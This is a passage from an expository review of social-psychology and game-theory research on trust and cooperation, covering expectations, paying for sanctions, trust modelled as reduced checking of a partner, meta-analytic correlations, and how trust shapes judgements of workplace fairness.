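The result for proselfs in the prisoner's dilemma is what the model implies when g is zero. The result in the assurance game is more surprising. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays $4, defecting against a cooperator pays $3, and the other two payoffs stay at $2 and $1. Even a completely selfish player should then cooperate if p is above one half, because cooperating with a cooperator earns a dollar more than exploiting one. Expectations should therefore matter to proselfs in this game, and a signal of trust should make them more likely to cooperate.

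One way to reconcile the two is that proselfs were already confident enough that their partner would cooperate. A player who sees that cooperating is in the partner's interest has a reason to expect it without judging the partner's character, so a signal of trust adds little.

Pooled data give less support to the idea that only prosocials act on their expectations. Pletzer and colleagues combined ten studies that reported the correlation between expected and actual cooperation separately for prosocials and proselfs. The correlation was .68 among 1,549 prosocials and .58 among 692 proselfs, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = .069). In one of the larger studies, with 680 people, the correlation was slightly higher among proselfs. Boone and others found a correlation of .77 for prosocials and .47 for proselfs, which is in the predicted direction, but their study had only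 73 participants.

A correlation of .58 among people who supposedly want only money is hard to explain under the strict theory. Many of them may be less selfish than the label suggests, and some may still have a g above the greed in a given game. People may also decide to defect first and then expect others to do the same, in which case the expectation did not cause the choice.

### Trust, assurance and paying for sanctions

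Toshio Yamagishi, who created the General Trust Scale, distinguished trust from assurance, which is the expectation that someone will behave well because it is in their own interest. According to Balliet and Van Lange, trust in his sense is the expectation of good behaviour from someone who could gain by behaving badly, and it is based on beliefs about that person's dispositions, including how they feel about you.

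A player may expect a partner to cooperate because they trust the partner or because the incentives favor cooperation. In the threshold model, both reasons produce the same expected probability of cooperation, p, but they differ in what happens when the incentives change. Suppose an outside authority fines anyone who defects $2 in the $4, $3, $2 and $1 game. Defecting now pays $2 instead of $4 against a cooperator, and mutual defection pays nothing. Cooperating pays a dollar more whatever the partner does, so even someone with a very low opinion of people can expect a sensible partner to cooperate. If the fine is then removed, only players who trust the partner still have grounds for that expectation.

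Someone has to pay for the authority, however, and this creates a second dilemma, because everyone benefits from the sanctions whether or not they helped to pay for them. Van Lange and colleagues call the original problem the first-order dilemma and the problem of paying for sanctions the second-order dilemma. Contributing to the common pot is called elementary cooperation, and contributing to the system that punishes free riders is called instrumental cooperation.

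In 1986 Yamagishi used this distinction to revise goal/expectation theory into what he called the structural goal/expectation approach. In Pruitt and Kimmel's version, a person who wants mutual cooperation but doesn't expect it defects. Yamagishi thought that such a person could instead change the structure of the situation so that others will cooperate. People who realise that voluntary cooperation will fail should be the most willing to pay for sanctions. So distrustful people should contribute less than trusting people to the common pot when there are no sanctions, but more to a sanctioning system when they can set one up.

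Sanctions can work even if few people pay for them, so a person who expects others to free ride on both the pot and the sanctions may still have reason to pay for sanctions. If every dollar in the punishment fund takes two dollars from the worst free rider, one or two contributors to the fund can make free riding unattractive, whereas one or two contributors to the pot achieve very little.

Yamagishi's 1986 experiment with Japanese participants in groups of four supported the approach. Low trusters gave less than high trusters to the common pot when there was no sanctioning system, but they gave more to the sanctioning system. Yamagishi then replicated the main findings with Americans in 48 same-sex groups of four. These results are some of the more persuasive evidence for the theory, because if low trusters were just less generous, they would have given less to both.

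The comparison between the two countries gave the approach less support. As expected, the Americans were more trusting than the Japanese and cooperated more when there were no sanctions. The approach also predicted that the Japanese would contribute more to the sanctioning system, but that difference did not appear. This is a weaker test than the comparison of individuals, because people in two countries differ in many ways besides trust.

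In a meta-analysis of 83 studies with 7,361 participants in 18 societies, Balliet and Van Lange found that punishment in public goods games raised cooperation more in high-trust societies than in low-trust ones. This may be because people in high-trust societies can count on each other to contribute and to punish those who don't.

This does not contradict Yamagishi's results, because he measured who pays for sanctions, while the meta-analysis measured how much cooperation rises when people can punish. Distrustful people could want sanctions even where sanctions work badly. But the meta-analysis still suggests that sanctions are not a full substitute for trust, since a system that group members run themselves depends on their willingness to run it.

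Sanctions may also work partly through expectations. Shinada and Yamagishi (2007), in *Punishing free riders*, distinguish two complementary effects of punishment on cooperation. Punishment directly deters potential free riders by giving them something to lose. It also indirectly encourages people who would like to cooperate as long as others do, by giving them a reason to expect that others will. In the model, the direct effect lowers T and P, and the indirect effect raises p.

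### Trust as checking less

So far, "trust" has meant an expectation that leads to cooperation. Experimenters who infer trust from cooperative behaviour cannot tell whether one causes the other. Yamagishi, Kanazawa and colleagues, in *Separating Trust from Cooperation in a Dynamic Relationship*, therefore designed a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players decide how far to depend on their partner as well as whether to cooperate. The first decision measures trust and the second measures cooperation. Across six studies, players cooperated at very high rates, sometimes about 95% of the time on average, which is more than in standard prisoner's dilemmas.

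A more recent proposal, *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025), separates trust from cooperation by defining trust as reduced monitoring. It builds on the everyday idea that if I trust you, I don't have to keep checking what you are doing. Models of repeated games usually assume that players automatically know what their partner did in the last round, but finding out can take time and effort. An online buyer, for instance, may struggle to tell whether a seller has sent a genuine product or a fake.

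Perret and colleagues analyse a population of 100 simulated agents who play repeated two-person games and tend to copy the strategies of more successful agents. There are five strategies:

- Always cooperate.
- Always defect.
- Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It pays to check that move in every round.
- Trust-based cooperation, which plays tit-for-tat until the partner has built up a lead of three cooperative moves over defections. After that it cooperates and checks only a quarter of the time. If it catches the partner defecting, it goes back to tit-for-tat for good.
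- Trust-based defection, which cooperates until it has earned the partner's trust and then always defects.

Players who trust each other can earn more because they check less often. In most of the analysis, mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point a round, checking the other player's move takes away 0.25, and a game lasts 50 rounds. Two tit-for-tat players each earn 0.75 a round because they check every time. Two trust-based cooperators check in the first three rounds and then in about 12 of the remaining 47, so they each earn about 0.93 a round. But trusting also exposes them to trust-based defectors, who defect undetected for about four rounds on average before the next check.

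The benefits of trust-based strategies depend on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy when checking was moderately expensive, and having trust-based strategies available raised cooperation at every checking cost Perret and colleagues studied. In assurance games, which they call stag hunts, trust-based cooperation was also common, but without errors it did not raise cooperation. Players who reciprocate are needed only to start cooperation in these games. Unconditional cooperators then do well without ever paying to check, so trust adds little.

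The results change when players sometimes make the wrong move by accident. Tit-for-tat retaliates after a single slip, so two tit-for-tat players can lose many rounds of cooperation. A trust-based cooperator overlooks any slip in a round it doesn't check. With errors, trust raised cooperation in the stag hunt too, and in the prisoner's dilemma it helped most when players slipped 2 to 3% of the time. More trust did not always help. When trust-based players checked only 4% of the time instead of 25%, cooperation rose in the games with less temptation to exploit them and fell in the prisoner's dilemma, where that temptation is greatest.

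Goal/expectation theory implies that trust matters most in the assurance game. That game has fear but no greed, so even an entirely selfish player's choice depends entirely on what they expect their partner to do. In the model of Perret and colleagues, trust matters least in this game, at least when nobody makes mistakes. The two do not strictly conflict, because the theory concerns what people expect and the model concerns how often they check. But a researcher who finds that "trust" has no effect in an assurance game should say whether they measured expectations or checking.

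The evolutionary model describes strategies rather than people. All trusting agents share the same threshold and rate of checking, and they never regain trust after losing it. A natural way to add dispositional trust would be to let agents differ in how quickly they stop checking, but Perret and colleagues did not do this. They cite a repeated trust game experiment in which investors had to pay to learn what the other player had done. Investors checked less when checking had a cost, and less in later rounds, which resembles trust-based cooperation.

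An account based on checking explains little about cooperation in one-shot games between strangers, because there are no earlier moves to check. Boone and colleagues used such games in their experiments, and signals of trust still raised cooperation among prosocials. In those games, trust more likely leads to cooperation through expectations about the partner.

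## How strong the link between trust and cooperation is

A meta-analysis can estimate how strongly a trusting disposition is linked to cooperation better than a single experiment can, because it averages the results of many studies and measures how widely they differ. Balliet and Van Lange's meta-analysis of half a century of social dilemma experiments found average correlations with cooperation of .26 for dispositional trust and .58 for state expectations. Later work with many more studies puts the correlation for dispositional trust at about .15.

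### Which studies count

Balliet and Van Lange searched psychology and economics databases up to August 2011, and the earliest study they found dates from 1960. They also requested data from more than 150 researchers who had attended a conference on social dilemmas, and through an economists' mailing list.

To be included, a study had to have adult participants, a measure of dispositional trust or of expectations, and a game in which defecting always paid the individual more but mutual cooperation paid more than mutual defection. All players also had to have the same payoffs and information and choose at the same time. This excluded the trust game, where the sender and receiver have different roles and move one after the other. Sending money in that game is also a common measure of trust, so including it would have made it harder to separate trust from cooperation.

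The search produced 212 correlations, 65 for dispositional trust and 147 for expectations. Averaging those that came from the same study, such as one for each experimental condition, left 60 and 142 respectively. The studies of dispositional trust used questionnaires such as Rotter's, Wrightsman's and Yamagishi's. The studies of expectations mostly asked participants what they thought their partner would do, before or after they made their own choice. The studies covered 28 countries, though more than a third of the correlations came from the United States.

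### Two very different correlations

| | Dispositional trust | State expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of correlations | 60 | 142 |
| Average correlation with cooperation | .26 | .58 |
| 95% confidence interval | .22 to .31 | .54 to .62 |
| Shared variation | 7% | 34% |
| 90% prediction interval | .02 to .53 | 0 to 1 |
| Average after adding estimated missing studies | .21 | .63 |

Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that trust and cooperation have in common. Another way to interpret a correlation is to split people at the median on both measures. If both follow a bell curve, a correlation of .26 means that about 58% of the more trusting half are in the more cooperative half, compared with 42% of the less trusting half. For a correlation of .58, the figures are about 70% and 30%.

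The confidence interval is the margin of error around the average correlation, and the prediction interval is the range in which the true correlation in a new study would probably fall. For dispositional trust, the prediction interval runs from almost zero to twice the average. About three quarters of the variation between studies seems to reflect real differences between them, and the rest is chance.

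The last row adjusts for publication bias. If weak results tend to stay unpublished, the small studies in a meta-analysis will tend to show strong results. The trim-and-fill method estimates how many results are missing and adds them. For dispositional trust it added nine weak results, which lowered the average correlation to .21 and the shared variation to 4%. A second test for bias narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .07), so the true average for studies of this kind is probably between .21 and .26.

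For expectations, the method added 23 results above the average, which is the opposite of what publication bias would produce. Balliet and Van Lange point out that many of these studies were about something else, so their publication did not depend on how well expectations predicted cooperation.

Unsurprisingly, stated expectations predict cooperation better than dispositional trust does, since participants report them about the same partners and the same game within minutes of choosing. Expectations and choices may influence each other. Measurement error in trust questionnaires also weakens the correlation between dispositional trust and cooperation.

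Still, the comparison between .26 and .58 involves different sets of studies. At least 14 of the samples that Balliet and Van Lange list have both measures, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Samples | People per sample | Expectations | Dispositional trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, four samples, public goods and resource games | 108 to 124 | .33 to .80 | −.01 to .20 |
| Canada, three samples, public goods game | 80 to 116 | .50 to .51 | .07 to .31 |
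| Netherlands, four samples, public goods game | 50 to 159 | .56 to .73 | −.06 to .31 |
| Japan, three samples, prisoner's dilemma | 83 to 197 | .71 to .86 | −.10 to .52 |

The simple average over these samples is .60 for expectations and about .13 for dispositional trust. So the gap remains when the same people answer both questions, and it is wider than the gap between the overall averages.

A weak correlation between dispositional trust and cooperation is roughly what the expectation account implies. If dispositional trust affected cooperation only by raising expectations, its correlation with cooperation would equal its correlation with expectations multiplied by the correlation between expectations and cooperation. Naef and Schupp found that trust scores correlated at .23 with the return that senders expected in a trust game. Multiplying this by .58, the correlation between expectations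 and cooperation, gives .13. This is only a rough check, because the .23 comes from a different game, but it shows that a trait can affect cooperation through a strong predictor and still be a weak predictor itself.

### Whether trust matters more when interests conflict more

The main question Balliet and Van Lange wanted to answer was whether trust matters more in situations with a larger conflict of interest. They measured the conflict with the index of cooperation, which Rapoport proposed in 1967:

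index of cooperation = (R − P) / (T − S)

The denominator is the full range of payoffs in the game, which is the sum of greed, fear and the gain from mutual cooperation. The index is therefore the gain's share of that range. An index close to 1 means that the players' interests almost coincide, and one close to 0 means that they conflict sharply. The table gives the index for the usual $4, $3, $2 and $1 game, a milder version of it, and the two games that Ng and colleagues used to contrast fear with greed.

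| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed | Gain | Fear | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual game | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | .33 |
| Milder conflict | 4 | 3.50 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 | .67 |
| Game A | 35 | 30 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | .17 |
| Game B | 35 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 5 | .17 |

A similar formula applies to groups. In the public goods game that Fischbacher and colleagues used, a player gets 32 if everyone contributes, 20 if nobody does, 44 as the only free rider and 8 as the only contributor. The index is (32 − 20) / (44 − 8), or .33, the same as in the usual prisoner's dilemma. But the meta-analysis tested the index only in prisoner's dilemmas.

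Expectations predicted cooperation better in games with more conflict, which have a lower index. Across 70 correlations, the link weakened as the index rose (p = .004). Expectations and cooperation correlated at .65 in games with an index of .33 and at .45 in games with an index of .50. Newer studies tended to use games with more conflict, but the effect of the index remained after Balliet and Van Lange controlled for publication year, repeated play, payment and other features of the studies.

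The threshold model offers one explanation. Two players might both value mutual cooperation at an extra $2, but one puts the chance that their partner will cooperate at 70% and the other at 40%. In the usual game the threshold for cooperating is 50%, so only the first player cooperates. In the milder game the threshold is 25%, so both cooperate and the difference in their expectations no longer affects their choices.

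This explanation resembles an objection that Balliet and Van Lange consider. If nearly everyone cooperates in the mildest games, cooperation varies too little to correlate strongly with trust, even if trust matters. They reply that cooperation rarely exceeds 80% even in favourable games. They also tested whether the link weakened at both extremes, as it would if a lack of variation were the cause, and found no such curved relationship.

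There is much less evidence on dispositional trust. Only 25 studies had a usable index, and the effect was not statistically significant (p = .49). The estimated slope was −.14, with a margin of error from roughly −.54 to +.26, compared with −.60 for expectations. The link between dispositional trust and cooperation could depend on conflict almost as much as the link for expectations does, or not at all. The conclusion that "trust" matters more in sharper conflicts comes from an analysis that pooled both kinds of trust, and 70 of its 95 correlations concerned expectations.

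Parks and Hulbert's experiment suggests that dispositional trust matters more when there is a risk of exploitation. But they varied fear, which the index does not separate from greed. Games A and B have the same index, even though expectations matter more in games like A. Sorting games by fear and greed separately might therefore reveal more than sorting them by the index.

The correlation between expectations and cooperation was also stronger when individuals played each other (.60) than when groups did (.43). Balliet and Van Lange describe an experiment by Insko and others in which groups that thought they resembled each other expected more cooperation, and then tried to exploit it. This fits goal/expectation theory, in which expecting cooperation encourages exploitation when the goal is to beat the other side. No study had tested dispositional trust in games between groups.

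### Differences between studies and countries

The largest single sample for dispositional trust comes from Russia. Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni (2004), in *Trust, voluntary cooperation, and socio-economic background*, surveyed a deliberately varied group of students and other adults in rural and urban areas about trust and had them play a one-shot public goods game. In the meta-analysis, this study has 782 participants and a correlation of .10, so trust and contributions shared about 1% of their variation. Socio-economic background affected how trusting participants were but had no separate effect on their contributions, so the small correlation is less likely to be just a by-product of background.

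Other studies found correlations from −.10 to .62. Chance explains some of this range. The highest figure comes from an American experiment with 48 people, and two similar experiments in the same article found .19 and .24. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the differences among the three Japanese samples, which played prisoner's dilemmas with the same index. Their correlations were .52, .05 and −.10, and the margins of error around the highest and lowest do not overlap.

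Balliet and Van Lange also compared countries with at least four results. For dispositional trust there were only four:

| Country | Dispositional trust (number of results) | State expectations (number of results) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | .34 (21) | .48 (50) |
| Netherlands | .28 (14) | .70 (21) |
| Japan | .26 (7) | .72 (8) |
| Belgium | .12 (9) | .61 (8) |

The differences in each column are larger than chance would normally produce, but the countries' ranking depends on the measure. The United States has the strongest link for dispositional trust and the weakest of these four for expectations. If Americans simply relied more on trust when deciding whether to cooperate, the United States should have the strongest link on both measures.

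Differences between the experiments could explain much of this pattern. All the Belgian results for dispositional trust come from one-shot games, while most of the American ones come from repeated games. Repetition alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because the correlation across all countries was not significantly higher in repeated games (.30) than in one-shot games (.24). The choice of questionnaire and the type of participants may matter too. Balliet and Van Lange decline to speculate about the reasons, which seems right given how few studies there are per country.

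### A larger set of studies and a smaller correlation

Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (2020), examined 51 personality traits in 770 studies of economic games, using data collected up to November 2018. Dispositional trust, which they call "trust propensity", correlated with prosocial behaviour at .14 across all games (144 samples, 35,445 people) and at .15 in social dilemmas (93 samples). These correlations are corrected for the unreliability of the questionnaires, so the raw correlations are slightly lower.

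A correlation of .15 is a little over half the earlier .26, and means that trust and cooperation share about 2% of their variation. In the median split described earlier, 55% of the more trusting half would be in the more cooperative half, compared with 45% of the less trusting half.

Giving more weight to larger samples could have lowered Thielmann and colleagues' estimate, but it cannot be the main reason, because weighting the studies in the earlier meta-analysis by size lowers their average only to about .24. Unpublished data is a more likely explanation. Only 14 of the 212 correlations in the earlier meta-analysis were unpublished, while more than half of the effects in the later one were unpublished at the time of collection. Thielmann and colleagues found that published correlations were larger than unpublished ones for some traits, though they do not say which.

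The correlation between trust and cooperation was also stronger in studies that deceived participants, for example about whether their partner was real. I would not make much of this, because the same test on 36 traits gave only three significant results, and about two would be expected by chance.

The variation between games is more informative. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything.

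| Decision | Does the outcome depend on an unknown choice by someone else? | Samples | Correlation with dispositional trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social dilemmas | Yes | 93 | .15 |
| Sending money in the trust game | Yes | 44 | .16 |
| Making an offer in the ultimatum game | Yes | 9 | .04 |
| Dividing money in the dictator game | No | 19 | .13 |
| Returning money in the trust game | No | 27 | .11 |
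| Responding to an offer in the ultimatum game | No | 9 | .05 |

Thielmann and colleagues predicted that trust would matter only in games where players have to guess what others will do. But trusting people also gave more in the dictator game, where players have nothing to guess and no risk of being exploited, and the correlation was almost as strong as in social dilemmas. In their overall test, the researchers found no sign that trust mattered more in games with this kind of uncertainty.

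The expectation account does not explain the correlation of .13 in the dictator game. People who think well of strangers may also wish them well, so a trust questionnaire may partly measure generosity. The correlation in social dilemmas could then come from both generosity and expectations. The earlier multiplication gives the right size for that correlation but doesn't show that expectations produce it. The evidence is indirect because different people played the different games.

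Thielmann and colleagues also tested whether traits matter more when interests conflict more. Several traits that reflect concern for others' welfare, such as social value orientation, did matter more. They do not classify trust propensity as one of these traits, and they found no evidence that conflict made a difference for the traits they tested outside this group. The earlier finding about conflict therefore still lacks good support for trust propensity.

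The correlation of .15 between trust and cooperation is modest but not unusual for personality research. Social value orientation was the trait most strongly correlated with cooperation in the analysis, at .26 across games and .28 in social dilemmas. These figures are probably inflated, since researchers measure the orientation by having people divide money in hypothetical choices that look much like the games. Honesty-humility, a tendency to be fair even when one could get away with exploiting others, correlated with cooperation in social dilemmas at .18.

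People are also not perfectly consistent in how much they cooperate. Thielmann and colleagues cite research in which people's behaviour in one game correlated at about .40 with their behaviour in another, so nobody should expect people's responses to a few general statements about human nature to predict cooperation almost perfectly. A trait with a correlation of .15 may still matter for groups, because small differences add up over many people and decisions, but it is a poor guide to what a particular person will do.

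### Trust and punishment in 18 societies

The studies so far compare individuals, but *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013), a meta-analysis, compared whole countries. It found that punishment raised cooperation more in high-trust societies. The opposite result was also plausible, since people in a low-trust society may expect others to contribute only if they would otherwise be punished.

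All 83 studies used much the same public goods game. In a typical version, four players hold 10 units each, and the experimenter multiplies whatever they put in a shared pot by 1.5. The players then see what the others contributed and can pay 1 unit to take 3 from someone else. The effect of punishment is the difference in contributions between this game and the same game without punishment.

On average the effect was 0.77 standard deviations, or 0.57 after adding estimated missing studies. For trust, Balliet and Van Lange used the share of people in each country who said in the World Values Survey or its European counterpart that most people can be trusted, adjusted to the typical age of the participants. Some of the 18 societies show how varied the results are:

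| Society | Trusting answers | Effect of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 83% | 1.12 |
| Netherlands | 53% | 1.76 |
| Saudi Arabia | 53% | −0.15 |
| South Korea | 37% | 1.64 |
| United States | 30% | 0.81 |
| Russia | 28% | 0.03 |
| Greece | 26% | −0.16 |
| Turkey | 4% | 0.33 |

Trust alone explained 11% of the variation in the effect, with a standardised coefficient of .33 (p = .001). The coefficient stayed between .23 and .38 when Balliet and Van Lange controlled in turn for features of the experiments and for national differences such as wealth, democracy, inequality and religious attendance.

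The p-value probably makes the result look more certain than it is. The analysis treated 69 results as independent, but trust varies only between the 18 societies. Twelve societies contributed one result each, while the United States and the United Kingdom, whose trust scores are almost identical, contributed 15 each. A simple correlation that weights every society equally is about .41, similar in size to the reported effect, but with only 18 societies it is not significant at the usual threshold. Saudi Arabia, with high trust and no benefit from punishment, weakens the pattern considerably, and a single study can't show whether that result is typical of the country.

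Yamagishi's low trusters were willing to pay for sanctions, but sanctions do not necessarily work well where trust is low. One reason is that in some societies, participants punish free riders but also punish people who contributed more than they did. Researchers call punishing these higher contributors antisocial punishment, and it can discourage the people whose contributions sustained the shared pot.

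Balliet and Van Lange suggest that reactions to punishment also depend on trust. A free rider may take a fine as a fair reminder and feel guilty where people assume that others mean well, but may get angry and retaliate where they don't. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not measure guilt or anger. The influence could also run the other way, since people have better reasons to trust strangers where norms are enforced well.

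A pattern across societies also may not hold among the people within them. Testing whether Yamagishi's result about individuals holds in all 18 countries would require a trust score for each participant, but this analysis gave everyone in a country the same score.

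## Trust and judgements of fairness

Dispositional trust could affect cooperation by changing how people judge the treatment they receive, as well as what they expect. If a manager fills a post without advertising it, one employee might assume the manager was in a hurry, while another might assume favouritism. If trusting people tend to make the first assumption and distrustful people the second, they will disagree about how fair their workplace is and may therefore put in different amounts of effort.

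Most research on this idea concerns procedural fairness, the fairness of the process behind a decision rather than its outcome. For example, an employer can reject an applicant after reading all nine of their selection tests or only one. The outcome is the same, but the first procedure is fairer.

### Which comes first

Bianchi and Brockner note that employees of the same organisation often disagree widely about how fair it is. Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences in treatment, since managers consult some people more than others, but they argue that part of it comes from the person judging. People tend to interpret new information to fit what they already believe, and much of what happens at work is ambiguous enough to allow this. Bianchi and Brockner also cite a study by Gurtman and Lion, in which less trusting people were quicker to recognise words that describe untrustworthy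 behaviour.

Fairness heuristic theory, developed by the psychologist Allan Lind, holds that judgements of fairness come before trust. People who commit effort to an employer, a group or a state may gain from it, but those in charge may also exploit them. Since people often cannot tell whether an authority is trustworthy, they use the fairness of its procedures as a rule of thumb, or heuristic.

Van Dijke and Verboon (2010), in *Trust in authorities as a boundary condition to procedural fairness effects on tax compliance*, describe an experiment by Van den Bos, Wilke and Lind that supports the theory. Letting people voice their opinion increased their sense of fairness more when they did not know whether the authority was trustworthy than when they knew that it was or was not. *The Role of Authority Power in Explaining Procedural Fairness Effects* (van Dijke, de Cremer and Mayer, 2010) reports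 two field studies and a laboratory experiment showing that fair procedures matter more when the authority has more power, and that trust in the authority explains the effect of fair procedures. This also fits the theory, because a powerful authority can do more damage.

The two accounts can both be true, because Lind's theory is about trust in a particular authority, while Bianchi and Brockner's argument is about the general trust a person brings to a new job. A trusting person could interpret a new employer's early decisions favourably and still lose faith in that employer after a few bad ones. But a simple correlation between trust and perceived fairness fits either account.

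### Three studies of trusting employees

Bianchi and Brockner tested their idea in three studies. The figures here come from a manuscript dated November 2010, which covers only procedural fairness. Their 2012 article also covers interactional fairness, meaning how fairly people treat someone in person while carrying out a decision.

Bianchi and Brockner measured trust with the Schuessler items in the first study and with the three-question survey index in the second. Workers in the first study also rated four statements about their workplace, including one that management applies its procedures consistently. The second study used the 2002 and 2006 rounds of the General Social Survey. Its five fairness items included questions about how much say people had in their job and whether their employer handled promotions fairly.

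Trusting people gave higher fairness ratings in both studies, but they may have received better treatment. A supervisor may return an employee's trust, consult that employee more often and so make better-informed decisions about them. The third study therefore gave everyone the same information. Its 160 participants imagined applying for a job that required nine selection tests. Half read that the company had used all nine results, and half that it had used only one. Some also read that they had got the job, some read that they had not, and the rest read nothing about the result. They then rated how fair the selection process was.

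| | Workers online | US survey | Job vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 220 | 1,115 | 160 |
| Trust scale | 1 to 7 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 7 |
| Fairness scale | 1 to 7 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 7 |
| Extra fairness per point of trust (β) | .33 | .15 | .45 |
| 95% confidence interval | .18 to .49 | .10 to .20 | .23 to .66 |
| Correlation, other factors held constant | .28 | .18 | .31 |
| Shared variation | 8% | 3% | 10% |

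The β values are in scale points, so one more point of trust in the first study went with a third of a point more perceived fairness. This makes them hard to compare between studies with different scales. The correlations in the table follow from the test statistics that Bianchi and Brockner report:

correlation = t / √(t² + degrees of freedom)

For the first study, this gives 4.22 / √(4.22² + 215), or .28. The correlations are modest, but all are somewhat larger than the .15 that Thielmann and colleagues found between dispositional trust and cooperation in social dilemmas.

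The fairness question in the survey index probably did not produce the second study's result alone. To do so, it would have had to correlate at about .4 with perceived fairness at work to yield the observed correlation of .18. It correlates about that strongly with the other two questions in its own index, and a question about people in general seems unlikely to be as closely related to a set of questions about one's job.

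The vignettes are the best evidence that trust affects perception. Using all nine tests instead of one raised the average fairness rating by 1.14 points, from 3.53 to 4.67. Ratings rose by .45 for each point of trust, so two people would have to differ by about 2.5 points on the seven-point trust scale to disagree by as much. The procedure therefore mattered more than any ordinary difference in trust, but trust still mattered among people who had read the same vignette. The slope for trust was .55 for the unfair procedure and .39 for the fair one, and the difference was not statistically significant.

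If people interpret ambiguous treatment in line with their expectations, trust should matter most when treatment is most ambiguous. None of the three studies varied ambiguity. The vignettes were fairly clear about what the company did, though not about why. A third version that left out how many tests the company had used would have tested the proposed mechanism more directly.

### Is it just a sunny outlook?

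In the vignette study, Bianchi and Brockner checked whether trusting people might be cheerful people who rate everything highly. They measured self-esteem, emotional stability, negative affectivity (a tendency to feel distressed or scared) and life satisfaction. None of these significantly predicted how fair the process seemed in separate analyses that included the two experimental conditions.

This makes general cheerfulness a less likely explanation, but the test has weaknesses. The emotional stability measure had only two items and an alpha of .54, compared with .86 for trust. By the attenuation formula, an equally strong true relationship would appear about a fifth weaker for emotional stability than for trust. Self-esteem was measured with a single item. Bianchi and Brockner also did not report whether trust predicted fairness significantly better than the other traits did, and a significant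 result for one trait but not another does not establish that the two differ.

### What the mediation tests can show

Bianchi and Brockner also tried to establish the direction of the effect statistically. They reasoned that if trust makes people see their employer as fair, and perceived fairness makes them committed to it, then trust should predict commitment only through perceived fairness. In the first study, each additional point of trust was associated with .25 more points of commitment, but only .02 more once they controlled for perceived fairness. They found the same pattern for job satisfaction in the second study and for attraction to the company in the third.

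They then tested the reverse chain, in which fair treatment raises trust and trust raises commitment. If that were right, controlling for trust should weaken the link between fairness and commitment, but the slope stayed at .69.

There is another possibility that these tests cannot rule out. Fair treatment might make people more committed to their employer and, separately, more trusting in general. The correlations in the first study show why this is a problem:

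- trust and perceived fairness: .29
- perceived fairness and commitment: .76
- trust and commitment: .23

If trust affects commitment only through fairness, the correlation between trust and commitment should equal the product of their correlations with fairness, .29 × .76 = .22. The same is true if fairness separately affects both trust and commitment. The data fit both explanations equally well, and controlling for fairness removes the link between trust and commitment in either case.

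General trust is probably harder to change than an opinion of one's boss, which counts in favour of Bianchi and Brockner's view that trust affects judgements of fairness. But they also cite work by Kohn and Schooler showing that years of workplace conditions can influence personality. Someone who has spent a decade under an arbitrary manager may well come to trust people less in general.

The vignette study avoids this problem because an imaginary employer could not have shaped participants' personalities. However, participants answered the trust questions after rating the company, and calling it unfair may have made them more likely to agree that it is hard to know whom to trust. This could explain part of the correlation. Naef and Schupp found that question order shifted trust answers only slightly, so it is unlikely to explain the whole correlation, but their respondents had not just judged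 how a company treated them. Measuring trust a few weeks before the ratings would have ruled this out.

Trust therefore probably influences how fair a procedure seems, at least in written scenarios. It is still unclear how much of the correlation among real employees comes from this influence, and how much comes from better treatment or from the effects of fairness on trust.

### When treatment contradicts expectations

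Trust does more than make people lenient. Bianchi, Brockner and colleagues (2015), in *Trust in decision-making authorities dictates the form of the interactive relationship*, found that it also affects how outcomes and procedures combine to shape people's reactions. They wanted to explain why people in some earlier studies reacted especially badly when both were unfair, while people in others reacted especially well when both were fair.

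Across three studies, the answer depended on trust in the authority. The ratings below, out of 10, are invented to show the two patterns.

| | Both fair | Only the outcome fair | Only the procedure fair | Both unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the authority | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Distrusts the authority | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

People who trust the authority expect decent treatment. A bad outcome or an unfair procedure alone barely changes their view, but the two together do. People who distrust the authority expect to do badly, and their view improves only when both the outcome and the procedure are fair. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that people's reactions follow their expectations unless both the outcome and the procedure contradict them, in which case people react to what happened. Brockner, Bianchi and Van den Bos describe the same pattern for employees' trust in management across five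 studies, though these may overlap with the other three.

This limits the idea that people see what they expect to see, since they register contrary evidence when there is enough of it. The vignette study did not show the pattern, as trust did not interact with the procedure, the outcome or the combination of the two. But it had only 160 people across six conditions, so it could easily have missed an interaction. It also measured general trust and asked how fair the process was, while the 2015 studies concerned trust in the authority making the decision and people's reactions to that decision.

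Studies disagree about whether fair procedures increase cooperation more when people trust an authority or when they distrust it. In *The effects of trust in authority and procedural fairness on cooperation*, De Cremer and Tyler (2007) found across two experiments and two field studies that fair procedures raise cooperation mainly when people trust the authority. Van Dijke and Verboon found the opposite for taxes. In their experiment with 60 students, a fair tax office increased compliance only after the researchers had prompted participants to think of untrustworthy authorities. Their field study found a similar pattern while controlling for penalty size and the risk of getting caught.

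Van Dijke and Verboon think their results differ from De Cremer and Tyler's because the studies examined different kinds of procedure. De Cremer and Tyler studied voice, and people who distrust an authority may assume that it will ignore what they say. Accuracy and consistency are features of the authority's own conduct, so even distrustful citizens can learn something from them.

The 2015 pattern does not obviously resolve the disagreement. When the outcome is unfair, a fair procedure in the invented table adds four points for a trusting person but only one for a distrustful person. If people experience a tax bill as a bad outcome, fair procedures should matter most to those who trust the tax office, but Van Dijke and Verboon found the reverse. Some citizens, however, may consider their tax bill fair.

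### From workplaces to social dilemmas

Bianchi and Brockner measured commitment, job satisfaction and attraction to an employer, but not cooperation. Their findings may not extend to the simplest social dilemmas. In a one-shot public goods game, everyone decides at the same time, so players have no procedure or past behaviour to judge when they choose, although trust can still affect what they expect.

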